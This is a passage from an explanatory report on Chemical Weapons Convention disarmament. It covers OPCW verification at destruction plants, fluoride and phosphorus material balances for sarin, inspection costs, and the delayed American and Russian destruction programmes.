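The treaty requires plain irreversibility for the metal. Cutting a bomb in half or crushing a shell makes it unusable, and recycling the scrap puts it beyond repair, but Walker points out that a foundry could still cast the steel into new munitions. The treaty's words "as such" resolve this legally, because the old shell is gone for good even if its steel is not. In practice, only inspections of other sites could reveal new shells.

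A more basic objection is that no disarmament is irreversible. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that a state able to build nuclear weapons from scratch once could do so again much more easily, because people now know that it is possible and many understand the basics. It also argues that the time and cost of rearming are questions of degree, which fit badly with a word as absolute as "irreversible". The argument applies to chemical weapons too, since the knowledge and the chemical industry both survive.

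A state that has destroyed its stockpile may still be able to make more, but to get back 10,000 tonnes of agent it must make 10,000 tonnes again. That takes a plant, raw materials and time, all of which give others a chance to notice. Existing agent cannot be copied, so each tonne destroyed leaves the state with one tonne less. *Disposal, Destruction and Disarmament* (Tracy, 2023) makes the general point that eliminating stockpiled weapons helps make arms reductions permanent, although it is often technically complex and costly.

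Once weapons and the plants that made them are destroyed, the Convention deals with the remaining capability by monitoring industry and allowing challenge inspections. Walker describes this as its second phase, meant to prevent the weapons' return. Deciding when this phase should end has been difficult at some former weapons plants. A state may convert such a plant to peaceful production if the Executive Council approves, and inspectors keep extensive rights there for ten years in case the state converts it back. When the ten years began to run out, Russia objected to any further checks, while other Council members wanted modest ones. In 2012 they compromised on at least one more inspection of each plant, followed by five more years of monitoring.

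## How inspectors confirm that weapons were destroyed

Inspectors have to follow the weapons through a destruction plant while it runs, because the drums of salt and pressed steel left afterward could have come from 1,000 sarin shells or from 900. Paragraph 50 of the treaty's rules on destruction, in the text published by FAS, has them confirm the identity and quantity of the weapons going in, and confirm that the plant destroyed them.

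### Before the plant starts

Preparation takes at least nine months. The Verification Annex sets these minimum intervals:

| Days before destruction starts | Step |
|---|---|
| 270 | The Technical Secretariat gives the state a draft inspection plan for comment |
| 240 | Inspectors make an initial visit to the plant |
| 180 | The Executive Council finishes reviewing the agreed plan |
| 60 | Inspectors gain access to oversee and test the monitoring equipment and to carry out a final engineering review |

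The Secretariat drafts the plan from the drawings and process data that the state has submitted. During the initial visit, inspectors judge whether the plan suits the actual building. If the Secretariat and the state cannot settle a difference, the Council takes it up. The plan takes effect if no Council member objects, so any one of the 41 governments on the Council can force a discussion while there is still time to change the plan. The Conference decides whatever the Council cannot resolve.

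The state and the OPCW negotiate a facility agreement for each destruction plant, which sets out the details of its inspection. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000) is a template with blanks for the sampling points, the location of instruments, the records the plant must keep and the amount of toxic chemical that may remain in the waste. It lets inspectors use the engineering review to check that the plant's design matches what the state reported and that the monitoring equipment works.

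Under the model agreement, inspectors may ask to install instruments in the holding area, the disassembly area, the areas where the plant treats agent and metal, and the areas for solid, liquid and gaseous waste. Each installation needs the state's consent. A state could withhold consent to keep a camera out of an area it would rather not have monitored, but it would have to do so during negotiations that the Council reviews. The treaty also separately requires the state to ensure that inspectors can verify its process.

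These documents change as plants change. The OPCW's *Modifications to the Facility Agreement* (2018) altered an agreement the Council had already approved for the explosive destruction system at Pueblo, Colorado. In 2023, the United States submitted amendments for Blue Grass when it added a step to separate rockets from their motors.

Plants already running when the Convention took effect in April 1997 could not follow this timetable, so they worked under transitional arrangements for the first 390 days. Inspectors could then require such a plant to stop for up to 60 days while they installed and tested equipment.

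### Following one shipment

The state gives the leader of the inspection team at the plant four hours' written notice of a shipment. The notice lists the depot, the types and quantities of weapons, any tagged items, the means of transport, and the expected departure and arrival times. The team can then compare the notice with the depot's inventory and with what arrives.

When a shipment arrives, inspectors verify its contents before the plant destroys any of it. They may seal the transport containers, and the seals stay in place until workers open the containers in front of the inspectors. The weapons then go to a temporary holding area, where inspectors can count them and tag more items for sampling. Because the area contains live weapons, inspectors monitor it as they would a depot.

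Next, inspectors count the munitions as machines feed them into the process. When the machines open a tagged shell, inspectors can check the identity of the agent inside. They then monitor the reaction's temperature, pressure and chemical concentrations, and check that the end-product is a type the facility agreement allows. They separately confirm that the plant has mutilated the metal bodies after removing the agent. Inspectors may also search vehicles leaving the plant for stolen agent, under procedures in the facility agreement.

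The counts have to agree at each stage. Suppose, as an illustration, that the holding area contains 120 shells in the morning, 480 arrive during the day and the plant processes 450. There should be 150 left in the evening:

120 + 480 − 450 = 150

If inspectors find only 149 shells, they know that one has gone missing or somebody has miscounted since the morning. They can check that day's arrival records, feed counter and camera footage. Without daily counts, they might discover the shortage only at the end of the campaign and have to search months of records. At the end of each active phase of destruction, inspectors also compare the number of weapons removed from storage with the inventory of those remaining.

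Under the model agreement, the state must hand over the listed records within 24 hours of a request. If its measurement differs from the inspectors', both sides try to resolve the difference before the inspection period ends. If they fail, each may record its method and result. At the end of the inspection, the state's representative countersigns the team's preliminary findings, but signing means only that the representative has taken note of them, and the findings stay on record even if the state disagrees.

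Some of the material is treated away from the plant, and inspectors verify its destruction there too. In 2023 the OPCW verified the destruction of the liquid from Blue Grass's neutralisation process at a commercial waste plant in Port Arthur, Texas. The liquid mattered because neutralised nerve agent still contains a listed chemical. That year the OPCW also verified the destruction of rocket motors from Blue Grass and explosive components from Pueblo at a military depot in Anniston, Alabama.

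### Inspectors, cameras and plant data

While the last American plants were running, OPCW inspectors monitored and verified destruction on site around the clock, according to the OPCW (2023). The template for facility agreements assumes that inspectors work in shifts, in groups of at least two. They may go anywhere in the plant, subject to safety limits that the state and the OPCW have negotiated.

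Inspectors may not run the plant themselves. They must ask the state's representative to arrange any operation they want performed, which the representative has to do as far as possible, and they communicate with the plant's staff only through that representative. The state can refuse an inspection activity it considers dangerous, but it must explain why and offer another way to get the information. The inspectors record the refusal in their report. These rules protect the plant from accidents caused by outsiders, but a determined state could use safety as an excuse to refuse inspection activities.

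Inspectors cannot stand beside a furnace or a tank of sarin all day, so they watch the dangerous areas through closed-circuit television. They also read process screens, which display the kind of information operators use to control the plant. Cameras can show that 40 shells entered a machine in an hour, and temperature and flow readings can show that a process ran under the right conditions, but neither can show whether the shells or pipes contained chemical agent.

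Many of those readings come from instruments that belong to the state. Paragraph 68 of the rules allows inspectors to use the plant's routine data "with appropriate data authentication", which means establishing that a reading came from a particular instrument and that nobody changed it afterwards. The Annex does not prescribe a technique. One method is to seal the instrument and its cable in a tamper-evident enclosure. Another is to attach to each reading a code that only the instrument can produce, so that an altered reading no longer matches its code.

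Authentication cannot show that an instrument measured the right thing. If somebody warms a temperature probe with an electric heater, the probe will send a genuine reading of the heater's temperature. Inspectors therefore have to test the instruments, check their calibration and know where each one is. They can do this during the engineering review, before the plant starts.

Verification depended on inspectors being at the site, which became a problem in Syria because they could not always reach the weapons safely. In the OPCW's *Verification* (2015), scientific advisers recommended adding remote and automatic monitoring equipment, such as cameras that transmit images, to the list of equipment that inspectors may use. They also reported that the Secretariat kept verification data in separate units and lacked analytical tools for combining it, which is a weakness in a system that depends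 on comparing records from different places.

### What a chemical sample can show

The main laboratory method is gas chromatography combined with mass spectrometry. The instrument turns the sample into vapour, and a stream of gas carries it through a long, narrow tube coated on the inside. Compounds travel through the tube at different speeds, so they come out at different times. Each one then enters the mass spectrometer, which breaks its molecules into electrically charged fragments and measures their masses.

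A sarin molecule has a mass of about 140 units. It readily loses a group of one carbon and three hydrogen atoms, which has a mass of 15, leaving a fragment of 125. Other breaks produce other fragments, and together the fragments form a pattern. Chemists identify a compound by comparing this pattern, and the time at which the compound emerged, with reference data.

The reference library, the OPCW Central Analytical Database, held data on more than 5,000 compounds in 2014, according to an OPCW account of its sampling methods. Designated laboratories and the OPCW's own laboratory generate new entries, outside experts check them, and the Executive Council approves them. The method may fail to identify a compound that is missing from the database. This limitation matters less at a destruction plant, where inspectors know from the declaration which agent to expect, than in an investigation of an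 unknown chemical.

The method can usually detect a compound at about one part per million, which is ten grams in a tank holding ten tonnes of neutralised liquid. A clean result from a well-mixed tank would therefore mean that no more than roughly ten grams of sarin remained.

When inspectors take an authentic sample, they divide it into eight portions. The state keeps one as a reference, two are analyzed at the site, and the inspectors set aside five in case they need off-site analysis. If they do, at least two independent laboratories receive samples. At destruction plants, inspectors also have the right to monitor the plant staff's analyses and to receive samples on request.

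The OPCW account says that chemical analysis provides "unambiguous evidence" that a listed chemical is present, but it also lists false positives among the greatest difficulties. According to the scientific advisers, eight of the 21 laboratories designated by the OPCW for outside analysis were under suspension in January 2015 for poor results in recent proficiency tests. These failures show why the OPCW sends samples to more than one laboratory, but they do not imply that the laboratories would miss a tonne of sarin, because the tests use difficult samples with traces of several chemicals.

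If a state diverted its sarin and filled the tank with sodium hydroxide solution, a sample from the tank would contain no sarin, just as it would if the sarin had been destroyed. Inspectors therefore have to show both that no agent is left and that the expected amount reacted.

### A material balance for one tonne of sarin

The following calculation uses invented quantities for illustration. How inspectors examine the end-product depends on each plant's facility agreement, and they may not measure fluoride.

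Every sarin molecule contains one fluorine atom. The molecule has a mass of 140.1 units and the fluorine atom 19.0, so fluorine makes up 19.0/140.1, or 13.56 per cent, of the weight. One tonne of pure sarin contains 135.6 kilograms. When sodium hydroxide neutralises the sarin, the fluorine comes off as fluoride and stays in the liquid. Chemists can measure the fluoride and work backwards to the amount of sarin:

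sarin destroyed = fluoride in the tank × 140.1/19.0

Suppose the plant reports that it has neutralised 1,000 kilograms of sarin in a tank that now holds 10,000 litres. The inspectors measure 13.56 grams of fluoride per litre, or 135.6 kilograms in the whole tank, which corresponds to 1,000 kilograms of sarin. If they had measured only 12.2 grams per litre, the tank would hold 122 kilograms of fluoride, enough for about 900 kilograms of sarin, and the plant would have to explain the other 100 kilograms.

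A small difference between the expected and measured fluorine may have an innocent explanation. Some agent clings to the shells after draining and goes to the metal furnace, so its fluorine never reaches the tank. Old sarin may also have decomposed in the shell, leaving fluorine compounds stuck to the steel. Fluorine left over from manufacture can instead raise the measured amount. Inspectors need to know the agent's purity and how much of it stayed in the shells before they can draw a conclusion.

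Measurement error can also hide missing sarin. If the fluoride measurement is accurate to within 2 per cent, the estimate for one tank is uncertain by 20 kilograms of sarin, so a state could hold back 15 kilograms undetected. Over 100 tanks, the missing sarin would add up to 1,500 kilograms, far more than the uncertainty of about 200 kilograms that remains after random errors largely cancel. But if the instrument always reads 2 per cent too high, the errors add up to two tonnes and could hide all of the missing sarin. A second instrument, calibrated separately, would help to expose this.

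A state could fake the fluoride more directly. If it diverted 100 kilograms of sarin and neutralised the other 900, the tank would be short of 13.6 kilograms of fluoride. The state could replace that with about 30 kilograms of sodium fluoride, an ordinary industrial salt, and the fluoride test would again indicate 1,000 kilograms of sarin.

Sarin also contains phosphorus, at 22.1 per cent of its weight. The phosphorus remains bound to a carbon atom through both stages of neutralisation, so measuring only phosphorus in that form gives a second estimate. Adding sodium fluoride does not change it:

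| Measurement | 1,000 kg neutralised | 900 kg neutralised | 900 kg neutralised, sodium fluoride added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent weighed on its way into the tank | 1,000 kg | 900 kg | 900 kg |
| Fluoride in the tank | 136 kg | 122 kg | 136 kg |
| Phosphorus bound to carbon in the tank | 221 kg | 199 kg | 199 kg |

A cheating state could also correct the phosphorus content, but not with fertiliser, because its phosphorus is not bound to carbon. The state would need something like 69 kilograms of methylphosphonic acid, a listed chemical that it would have to make or obtain without attracting attention, then get past the inspectors and into the tank.

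Even with a perfect chemical forgery, the state would have to make the scale or flow meter record 100 kilograms that never passed through it. Taking the agent from whole shells would leave the count short, and if the state took a little from each shell, inspectors might find the tagged shells underfilled. The state would also have to move the stolen sarin from the drainage line to the gate, past the cameras and vehicle checks. Each step might be possible, but the false figures would have to agree with one another.

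The checks give this protection only if they are independent. Suppose that a count, a camera and a chemical test each have an even chance of missing a particular theft. If they fail independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. But if all three send their results through one computer that the state can alter, a single alteration could hide the theft from all of them. This is a reason for inspectors to be there in person, bring their own instruments, use sealed equipment and keep control of samples.

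The balance works best with chemicals that are uncommon in the plant. A tonne of mustard contains about 446 kilograms of chlorine, but ordinary salt also contains chloride, so a cheat could easily add it and innocent contamination could distort the result. For mustard, inspectors would need to rely more on weighing the agent and measuring its organic reaction products.

### Inspectors, days and money

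Keeping inspectors at a plant continuously takes a great deal of staff time. In 2023, the OPCW spent 2,572 inspector-days at three American destruction plants, 44 per cent of its total. The plants destroyed 358 tonnes of agent that year, so verification took about seven inspector-days per tonne. The 196 inspections of industrial sites took 2,234 inspector-days.

If all of those days had fallen before the last munition was destroyed on 7 July, about 14 inspectors would have been on duty across the three plants each day on average. The real average was lower because inspectors kept monitoring the treatment of rocket parts at Blue Grass after that date. The cost per tonne also depends on how fast a plant works, since the plant needs inspectors at night whether it destroys ten tonnes in a day or none.

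In its early years, the organisation devoted more than 85 per cent of its resources to declarations and to verification at weapons sites and in the chemical industry, according to *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by IDSA, an Indian defence research institute. The share later fell below half.

A possessor state reimburses the OPCW for verification and provides its inspectors with lodging, meals, transport, interpreters and office space. Governments soon disagreed about what the reimbursement covered. According to a paper published by the Italian institute IAI, the large possessor states wanted to pay as little as possible. For the 1998 budget, member states agreed on temporary wording that could be read in different ways. Some feared that Russia would take it to mean that possessor states owed only operational costs and that the OPCW would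 pay the inspectors' salaries.

The arrangement also made the OPCW's income hard to predict. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), an audit for the U.S. Senate, found that the organisation had overestimated the reimbursements it would receive. It also found that states with weapons-related facilities owed the OPCW more than $2 million in June 2002, when its budget for the year was about $54 million. According to the audit, the OPCW expected the number of working destruction plants to double from six to twelve by 2006, and its deputy head thought the budget might have to rise by half.

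Because of the shortfall, the OPCW carried out fewer inspections in 2001 and planned further cuts for 2002, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons*. In remarks reported by Scoop, the American representative, Eric Javits, said the organisation budgeted for the income it expected from inspecting a destruction plant, and did not receive that money if the plant was delayed. He said the OPCW had been forced in 2001 to cut industrial inspections and other programmes "savagely" to balance its budget. A late start at a nerve agent destruction plant could therefore leave fewer inspectors available for ordinary chemical factories elsewhere.

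Disputes over money are easier to document than equipment failures inside the destruction plants. Instruments for examining closed munitions had problems early on, but these mattered less at the plants, which open most shells anyway. The exceptions are shells that go whole into a detonation chamber.

### What the certificate asserts

The OPCW confirms destruction in stages. The state reports the amounts destroyed at each plant within 60 days after each annual destruction period ends. After each period, the Secretariat confirms the state's declaration that it has destroyed the designated quantity. According to the OPCW, the state has 30 days after the whole programme ends to certify that it has destroyed all its declared chemical weapons, and the Secretariat then confirms this.

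The claim of destruction therefore comes from the state. The Secretariat confirms that the state destroyed the quantity of weapons it had designated from its declared stock. It does not certify that the state has no chemical weapons, because inspectors count, sample and film only the weapons that the state brings to the plant.

Inspectors verified the destruction of Russia's chemical weapons at seven plants, the last of them at Kizner. On 11 October 2017, the head of the OPCW gave a Russian deputy minister a "memorable certificate" marking the full destruction of 39,967 tonnes of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2017). That is about 1,000 tonnes less than the figure in the older fact sheet by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The 39,967 tonnes include only the agent, not the munitions, according to *Celebrating a milestone* (2017) by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

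Once the Secretariat has confirmed that destruction at a plant is complete, the facility agreement expires, no later than 30 days after the state's notification. Inspectors then lose the access it gave them, and the plant can close. A government that later suspects the state of keeping weapons has to pursue the matter under other parts of the Convention.

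## The American and Russian programmes and their missed deadlines

The Technical Secretariat's annual confirmations also showed whether a state was keeping to the Convention's timetable. The United States and Russia, which had declared more than nine tenths of the world's chemical weapons, both missed the latest completion date the Convention allowed, 29 April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

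### The order of destruction

When two rivals agree to disarm, each has a reason to go second. If one destroys its weapons quickly while the other delays, it faces a still-armed opponent for several years. The Verification Annex, in the text published by FAS, therefore lists "undiminished security during the destruction period" among the concerns behind its timetable. It bases the order of destruction on "the principle of levelling out", which it does not define, though the steps it sets make the meaning fairly clear.

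A state had to destroy at least 1 per cent of its Category 1 weapons within three years of the treaty taking effect, 20 per cent within five years, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten, by 29 April 2007. Because these steps were percentages, a state with a larger stock had to destroy more tonnes to meet each one. Russia's 39,967 tonnes exceeded the American stock by about 12,200 tonnes. If both states had destroyed exactly 20 per cent, the difference would have fallen to about 9,800 tonnes, and at 45 per cent to about 6,700.

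The early steps are small because a state first has to build a plant and learn to run it. The 1 per cent step required the United States to destroy only 278 tonnes and Russia 400. A state that met it gave up almost none of its arsenal but showed inspectors a working plant, which gave its rival some reason to continue. The required pace then rises from 9.5 per cent of the stock a year between years three and five to more than 18 per cent between years seven and ten, which for Russia meant about 7,300 tonnes a year.

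The Annex has simpler rules for Category 2 and 3 weapons, which a state had to destroy within five years in equal annual instalments. A state had to destroy the two ingredients of binary weapons in matching amounts, so that it could not earn credit for destroying one while keeping a large surplus of the other.

The drafters expected some delay. A state that could not reach one of the first three steps could ask the Conference for more time, but it still had to meet the next step in full. A state that could not finish in ten years had to apply for an extension by the end of the ninth. The Conference could grant only the shortest one necessary, which could "in no case" run past the fifteenth year. The Executive Council set conditions, which could include extra verification, and the state had to report its progress every 90 days.

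None of these paragraphs allows a state to stop because another has fallen behind, or sets a penalty for missing a deadline. If a state was late, the other governments had to decide how to respond under the Convention's general rules on compliance.

### Required and actual progress

| Date | Category 1 weapons to be destroyed | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1% | Met | No plant yet |
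| April 2002 | 20% | Met | No plant yet |
| April 2004 | 45% | About 28% (March) | At most 3% |
| April 2007 | 100% | More than 36% | At most 34% |
| End of 2010 | | 83% | 49% |
| End of 2011 | | 90% | 60% |
| April 2012 | 100%, final limit | Missed | Missed |
| Completion | | July 2023 | September 2017 |

In its *Request for Establishment of a Revised Date for the Phase 4 Deadline* (2006), the United States reported that it had met the first two steps early. The figures for the end of 2010 come from a legal study, *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), and those for the end of 2011 from the OPCW. The two upper limits for Russia are calculations. Until 2006 its only working plant was at Gorny, which destroyed 1,250 tonnes in all, or 3 per cent of the Russian stock. *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons* (Thränert and Tucker,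 2007) reports that all the possessor states together had destroyed 23,688 tonnes by the end of June 2007. The United States had destroyed at least 10,103 of those tonnes, which leaves at most 13,585 for Russia.

The Conference postponed the deadlines as the two states fell behind. It moved the American 45 per cent deadline to 31 December 2007 and, in the OPCW's *Proposal for a Date for the Completion of Phase 3* (2006), the Russian one to 31 December 2009. Most of the smaller possessor states also needed more time. India and a state that the OPCW does not name, identified by Thränert and Tucker as South Korea, both finished within their extensions. Albania never formally asked for an extension. It told the Council two days before its 2007 deadline that it would be late, and finished that July.

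These comparisons can easily confuse short tons with metric tonnes. *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States* (Nayan, 2023) reports that the country had destroyed 8,691 tonnes by March 2004, or 27.6 per cent of its stockpile. That would make the stockpile about 31,500 tonnes, which matches the American total in short tons, not in the metric tonnes that the OPCW uses. At 907 kilograms to the short ton, the stockpile was about 28,600 tonnes and the amount destroyed was about 7,900 tonnes.

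Even after conversion, the American total is about 800 tonnes higher than the 27,770 tonnes that the OPCW verified. This is at least partly because the United States began destroying chemical weapons in 1990, seven years before the treaty took effect, and the OPCW counted only what remained in April 1997. The plant at Tooele in Utah, for example, destroyed 232 tonnes of sarin before that date.

### The nine American sites

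The United States kept its weapons at eight mainland depots and on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. It built a destruction plant at each site because moving leaking nerve agent rockets across the country would have been dangerous.

| Site | Tonnes to destroy after April 1997 | Main method | Plant started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooele, Utah | 12,121 | Incineration | 1996 |
| Pine Bluff, Arkansas | 3,493 | Incineration | 2005 |
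| Umatilla, Oregon | 3,374 | Incineration | 2004 |
| Pueblo, Colorado | 2,371 | Neutralisation | About 2015 |
| Anniston, Alabama | 2,045 | Incineration | 2003 |
| Aberdeen, Maryland | 1,472 | Neutralisation | 2003 |
| Newport, Indiana | 1,152 | Neutralisation | 2005 |
| Johnston Atoll | 640 | Incineration | 1990 |
| Blue Grass, Kentucky | 475 | Neutralisation | 2020 (main plant) |

The tonnages come from the American request of 2006. Another 619 tonnes of ingredients for binary weapons, at Pine Bluff and Hawthorne, make up nearly all the rest of the declared stock. Tooele held 44 per cent of the total.

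The army preferred incineration, and its five incinerator sites held 78 per cent of the stock. Neutralisation was easier to adopt at Aberdeen and Newport, which stored their agent in large containers without explosives or shell bodies. Pueblo and Blue Grass held munitions, which the army had intended to burn until local opponents forced it to choose another method. Craig Williams, who led the citizens' advisory commission at Blue Grass, told Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, that the main challenge was "convincing the military to abandon their selected technology". He complained that the army had chosen incineration without asking the public.

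The change caused delays. In 2006, nearly a decade after the treaty took effect, both plants were still in design, and the government did not expect either to start before 2011. Pueblo started in about 2015 and the main plant at Blue Grass in 2020. Opposition does not explain all of this delay, since the new plants also had to be built and tested. Choosing incineration would not have guaranteed a quick start either, because residents and regulators also delayed the incinerators.

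The United States listed the causes of delay in its request. Environmental permits came late at every site. At Anniston, preparing the surrounding community for an emergency held up the start by seven months and restricted work for two more. After a worker at Tooele was exposed to a tiny amount of sarin, the plant had to write a new safety plan and train its staff in it, which took about eight months. Rockets caught fire as machines cut them up at Umatilla and Pine Bluff, and regulators in Oregon stopped work for three weeks until someone could find the cause or show that the plant was safe. Some of the mustard at Tooele turned out to contain mercury, which incineration would have released.

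Ageing weapons also slowed the work. Agent in some rockets had turned to gel or crystals that would not drain, so operators had to feed pieces of rocket into the furnace with the agent still inside. They did this slowly to avoid overloading the furnace, and some sites first needed changes to their permits. Each time a plant switched agents, it also had to shut down for cleaning and then show several regulators that it could work safely with the new agent.

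The Newport plant began neutralising VX in May 2005, but it had nowhere to send the resulting liquid because officials had not approved its shipment to a commercial waste plant. The United States counted the agent as destroyed only after the liquid had also been treated, so its table shows no destruction at Newport for 2005. The neutralised VX was no longer usable as a weapon, but the figures still included it in the American stockpile.

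In the same request, the United States asked for an extension to 29 April 2012 and admitted that it did not expect to finish by then. It attached a forecast for each site, which makes it possible to see where the programme later went faster or slower than planned:

| Share of the American stock destroyed | Forecast in 2006 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 45% | 45% |
| End of 2010 | 58% | 83% |
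| End of 2011 | 67% | 90% |
| All of it | By 2017 | July 2023 |

The forecast for 2007 exceeded the 45 per cent milestone by only 13 tonnes, but the United States reached it, according to Nayan. After that, the large plants destroyed weapons much faster than forecast. By the spring of 2009, the United States had destroyed more than 59 per cent of its stock, according to its *Statement to the Executive Council Organization*. Pueblo and Blue Grass together held 2,846 tonnes, or 10.2 per cent of the stock, so nearly everything left at the end of 2011 must have been at those two sites. The United States was therefore 11 years late largely because of the last tenth of its weapons.

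The cost estimates rose with the delays. In 2006 an American representative told the Executive Council that the government expected to spend more than $32 billion before it finished, according to the statement published by Scoop. That is more than $1.1 million for each tonne of the declared stock. The final cost was probably higher, because at the time the government expected to finish by 2017. Nayan quotes GAO as blaming the delays on incidents at the plants, permits, concerns about emergency preparedness and unfunded requirements. GAO also criticised the government's management of the programme.

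Pueblo destroyed its last munition on 22 June 2023. At Blue Grass, operators put the last one, an M55 rocket filled with sarin, on a conveyor on 7 July. Irene Kornelly, who headed the citizens' commission at Pueblo, told Rozei that the biggest issue there was now the closure of the plant, and that the community wanted to use the site in a way that would provide jobs.

### Russia's seven plants and who paid for them

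Russia adopted a federal programme for destroying its chemical weapons in 1996 but did not open its first destruction plant until December 2002, more than five years after the treaty took effect. By then the treaty's first two destruction deadlines had passed. Thränert and Tucker attribute the late start to technical, financial and bureaucratic problems.

The tonnages below are theirs, and the years come from Interfax's *Russia completes scrapping chemical weapons*.

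| Site | Approximate tonnes | Contents | Plant opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorny | 1,250 | Lewisite and mustard | 2002 |
| Kambarka | 6,300 | Lewisite | 2006 |
| Maradykovsky | 7,000 | Nerve agents and a mustard-lewisite mixture, in bombs | 2006 |
| Leonidovka | 6,900 | Nerve agents, in bombs | 2008 |
| Shchuchye | 5,400 | Nerve agents, mainly in artillery shells | 2009 |
| Pochep | 7,500 | Nerve agents, in bombs | 2010 |
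| Kizner | 5,700 | Nerve agents, in rockets and artillery shells | 2013 |

These rounded figures add up to 40,050 tonnes, within a quarter of one per cent of the 39,967 tonnes that the OPCW verified.

Russia relied mainly on neutralisation. At Maradykovsky, operators neutralised the agent inside the bomb casings so they did not have to drain it first. The resulting liquid still needed a second stage of treatment, and Russia planned to build incinerators for this. By 2007, Russia had not decided how to treat the liquid at Gorny and Kambarka, and Gorny had already been closed for more than a year.

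Both states measured their progress in tonnes of agent, so a tonne of lewisite counted as much as a tonne of nerve agent. Two states that had destroyed the same percentage of their stockpiles could therefore have given up weapons of quite different military value. Russia's first two destruction plants handled only blister agents, so its plants destroyed no nerve agent until Maradykovsky opened in September 2006, more than nine years after the treaty took effect. The United States had destroyed all the sarin and VX at Tooele by early 2006 and left the mustard for later.

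Foreign governments paid a large part of the cost of Russia's programme. Germany contributed 50 million euros to the plant at Gorny and most of the foreign aid at Kambarka, and the European Union and several European governments contributed to both. Maradykovsky was the first plant Russia financed entirely by itself. In 2002 the G8, a group of large industrial countries that then included Russia, promised up to $20 billion over ten years to secure and eliminate dangerous weapons, including Russian chemical weapons. When the Conference set Russia's final deadline, in the OPCW's *Proposal by the Russian Federation on Setting a Specific Date* (2006), it recorded the "substantial contribution of international assistance".

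The United States concentrated its money on Shchuchye and allocated more than $1 billion to the plant there. Thirteen other donors contributed. The site was close to the border with Kazakhstan and held the most modern part of the Russian stockpile, much of it in artillery shells small enough to carry. The Americans were therefore paying for protection against theft as well as disarmament.

Congress attached conditions to American funding for the Russian programme that Russia did not meet, and there were attempts to cut off the money in 2000 and 2001 and a nine-month delay in 2002. Congress then let President George W. Bush waive the conditions on grounds of national security. Construction stopped again in 2005 because Russian subcontractors all bid far more than expected, and the two governments did not agree until April 2007 that Moscow would manage the subcontracts.

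The plant was supposed to open in 2005 but opened in 2009. At its maximum rate of 1,700 tonnes a year, it needed more than three years to destroy its 5,400 tonnes, which left almost no margin before the April 2012 deadline. The United States needed Russia to finish the plant but had delayed it, partly because American legislators doubted Russia's good faith.

More money for Shchuchye would not have been enough for Russia to meet the deadline. The plant at Kizner, which held about 14 per cent of the Russian stock, opened in 2013, after the final deadline. During 2011 Russia destroyed roughly 4,000 tonnes, a little over half the rate that the treaty's last stage had required.

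Speaking by video link to Kizner on 27 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin ordered the destruction of the last munition. According to the Kremlin's *Chemical disarmament completed in Russia* (2017), a speaker at the event told him that Russia had finished three years ahead of schedule and more than six years before the Americans would. That schedule was Russia's own, and by then it ran to 2020. The original deadline had been 2007 (Sanders-Zakre, *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons*, 2017). Russia finished more than five years after the treaty's final limit.

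### How the OPCW handled the 2012 limit

In December 2006 the Conference set 29 April 2012 as the final date for both states. In its decision on the American request, the OPCW's *Request by the United States of America* (2006), it also repeated the treaty's reporting duties and asked the Director-General and the Council's chair to report on progress. The United States had already told the Council that it would probably miss the date and suggested that the Council consider what to do closer to the time.

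Thränert and Tucker warned in 2007 that the Convention would "enter into uncharted waters" if the United States or Russia missed its destruction deadline. They advised against amending the treaty. If technical difficulties beyond a state's control had caused the delay, they suggested, the Council could ask the state to correct the breach, as it had recently done with Albania. It could then set a new deadline, with intermediate steps and stronger verification.

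According to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Council also considered the treaty's rules on sanctions but did not think they offered a workable solution. Under Article XII, the Conference can suspend a state's rights if the state fails to meet a Council request within a set time, but the Council had made no such request to Russia or the United States. Suspending a state's rights also seemed unlikely to help it build a plant faster.

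On 1 December 2011, the Conference confirmed in the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) that no further extension was possible. Instead of choosing an amendment or sanctions, it decided that Russia, the United States and Libya, if they missed the date, should finish "in the shortest time possible" under the same verification as before and at their own expense. Libya's case was different because a heating unit at its plant had broken down in February 2011 and a United Nations embargo imposed during the civil war blocked the replacement part.

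The Conference added several duties:

- Each state had to submit a detailed plan and name a planned completion date.
- Each state had to report at every regular session of the Council on its progress and on what it was doing to speed up the work, and once a year to the Conference.
- The Director-General had to report separately, using information from the inspectors.
- Each state had to invite the Director-General, the Council's chair and a delegation from the Council to see its programme. The visits alternated between Russia and the United States, and the delegation was to meet legislators where possible.

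The Council had approved the text by 39 votes to 1, with one member absent, and the Conference adopted it by 101 votes to 1, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011). It was unusual for these bodies to hold a vote, and Iran cast the only vote against the text both times.

Iran, whose soldiers had suffered Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s, wanted the Conference to recognise the situation as non-compliance, report it to the United Nations as a threat to international peace, set a very short time for destroying the remaining weapons, and call a special conference to review the decision. The Conference did none of these. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, called the expected American delay a "clear-cut case of non-compliance", according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*. The American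 ambassador, Robert Mikulak, dismissed Gharib Abadi's speech as a "political rant". In *U.S. Exercises the Right of Reply to Iran*, he also denied an Iranian claim that the United States planned to keep some of its weapons.

Iran had a strong legal case. Under the treaty, the deadline may "in no case" fall after the fifteenth year, and the Conference accepted that it could not grant more time. A state with weapons left on 30 April 2012 had failed to meet its obligation, whatever its reasons. The Conference avoided the word non-compliance and noted that the delay would have causes "unrelated to the commitment" of the three states to destroying their weapons. The legal study describes the result as an informal non-compliance procedure, which tries to return a state to compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing.

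Iran was less convincing about who was at fault. Gharib Abadi criticised the United States, which had about a tenth of its stock left, but did not mention Russia, which had about 40 per cent left. Sergey Batsanov, a former chief Soviet and Russian negotiator of the treaty, thought that Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme than with chemical weapons. He thought the decision was good in the circumstances, because it recorded that the Convention's demands had not been met but allowed the two states to continue destroying their stocks.

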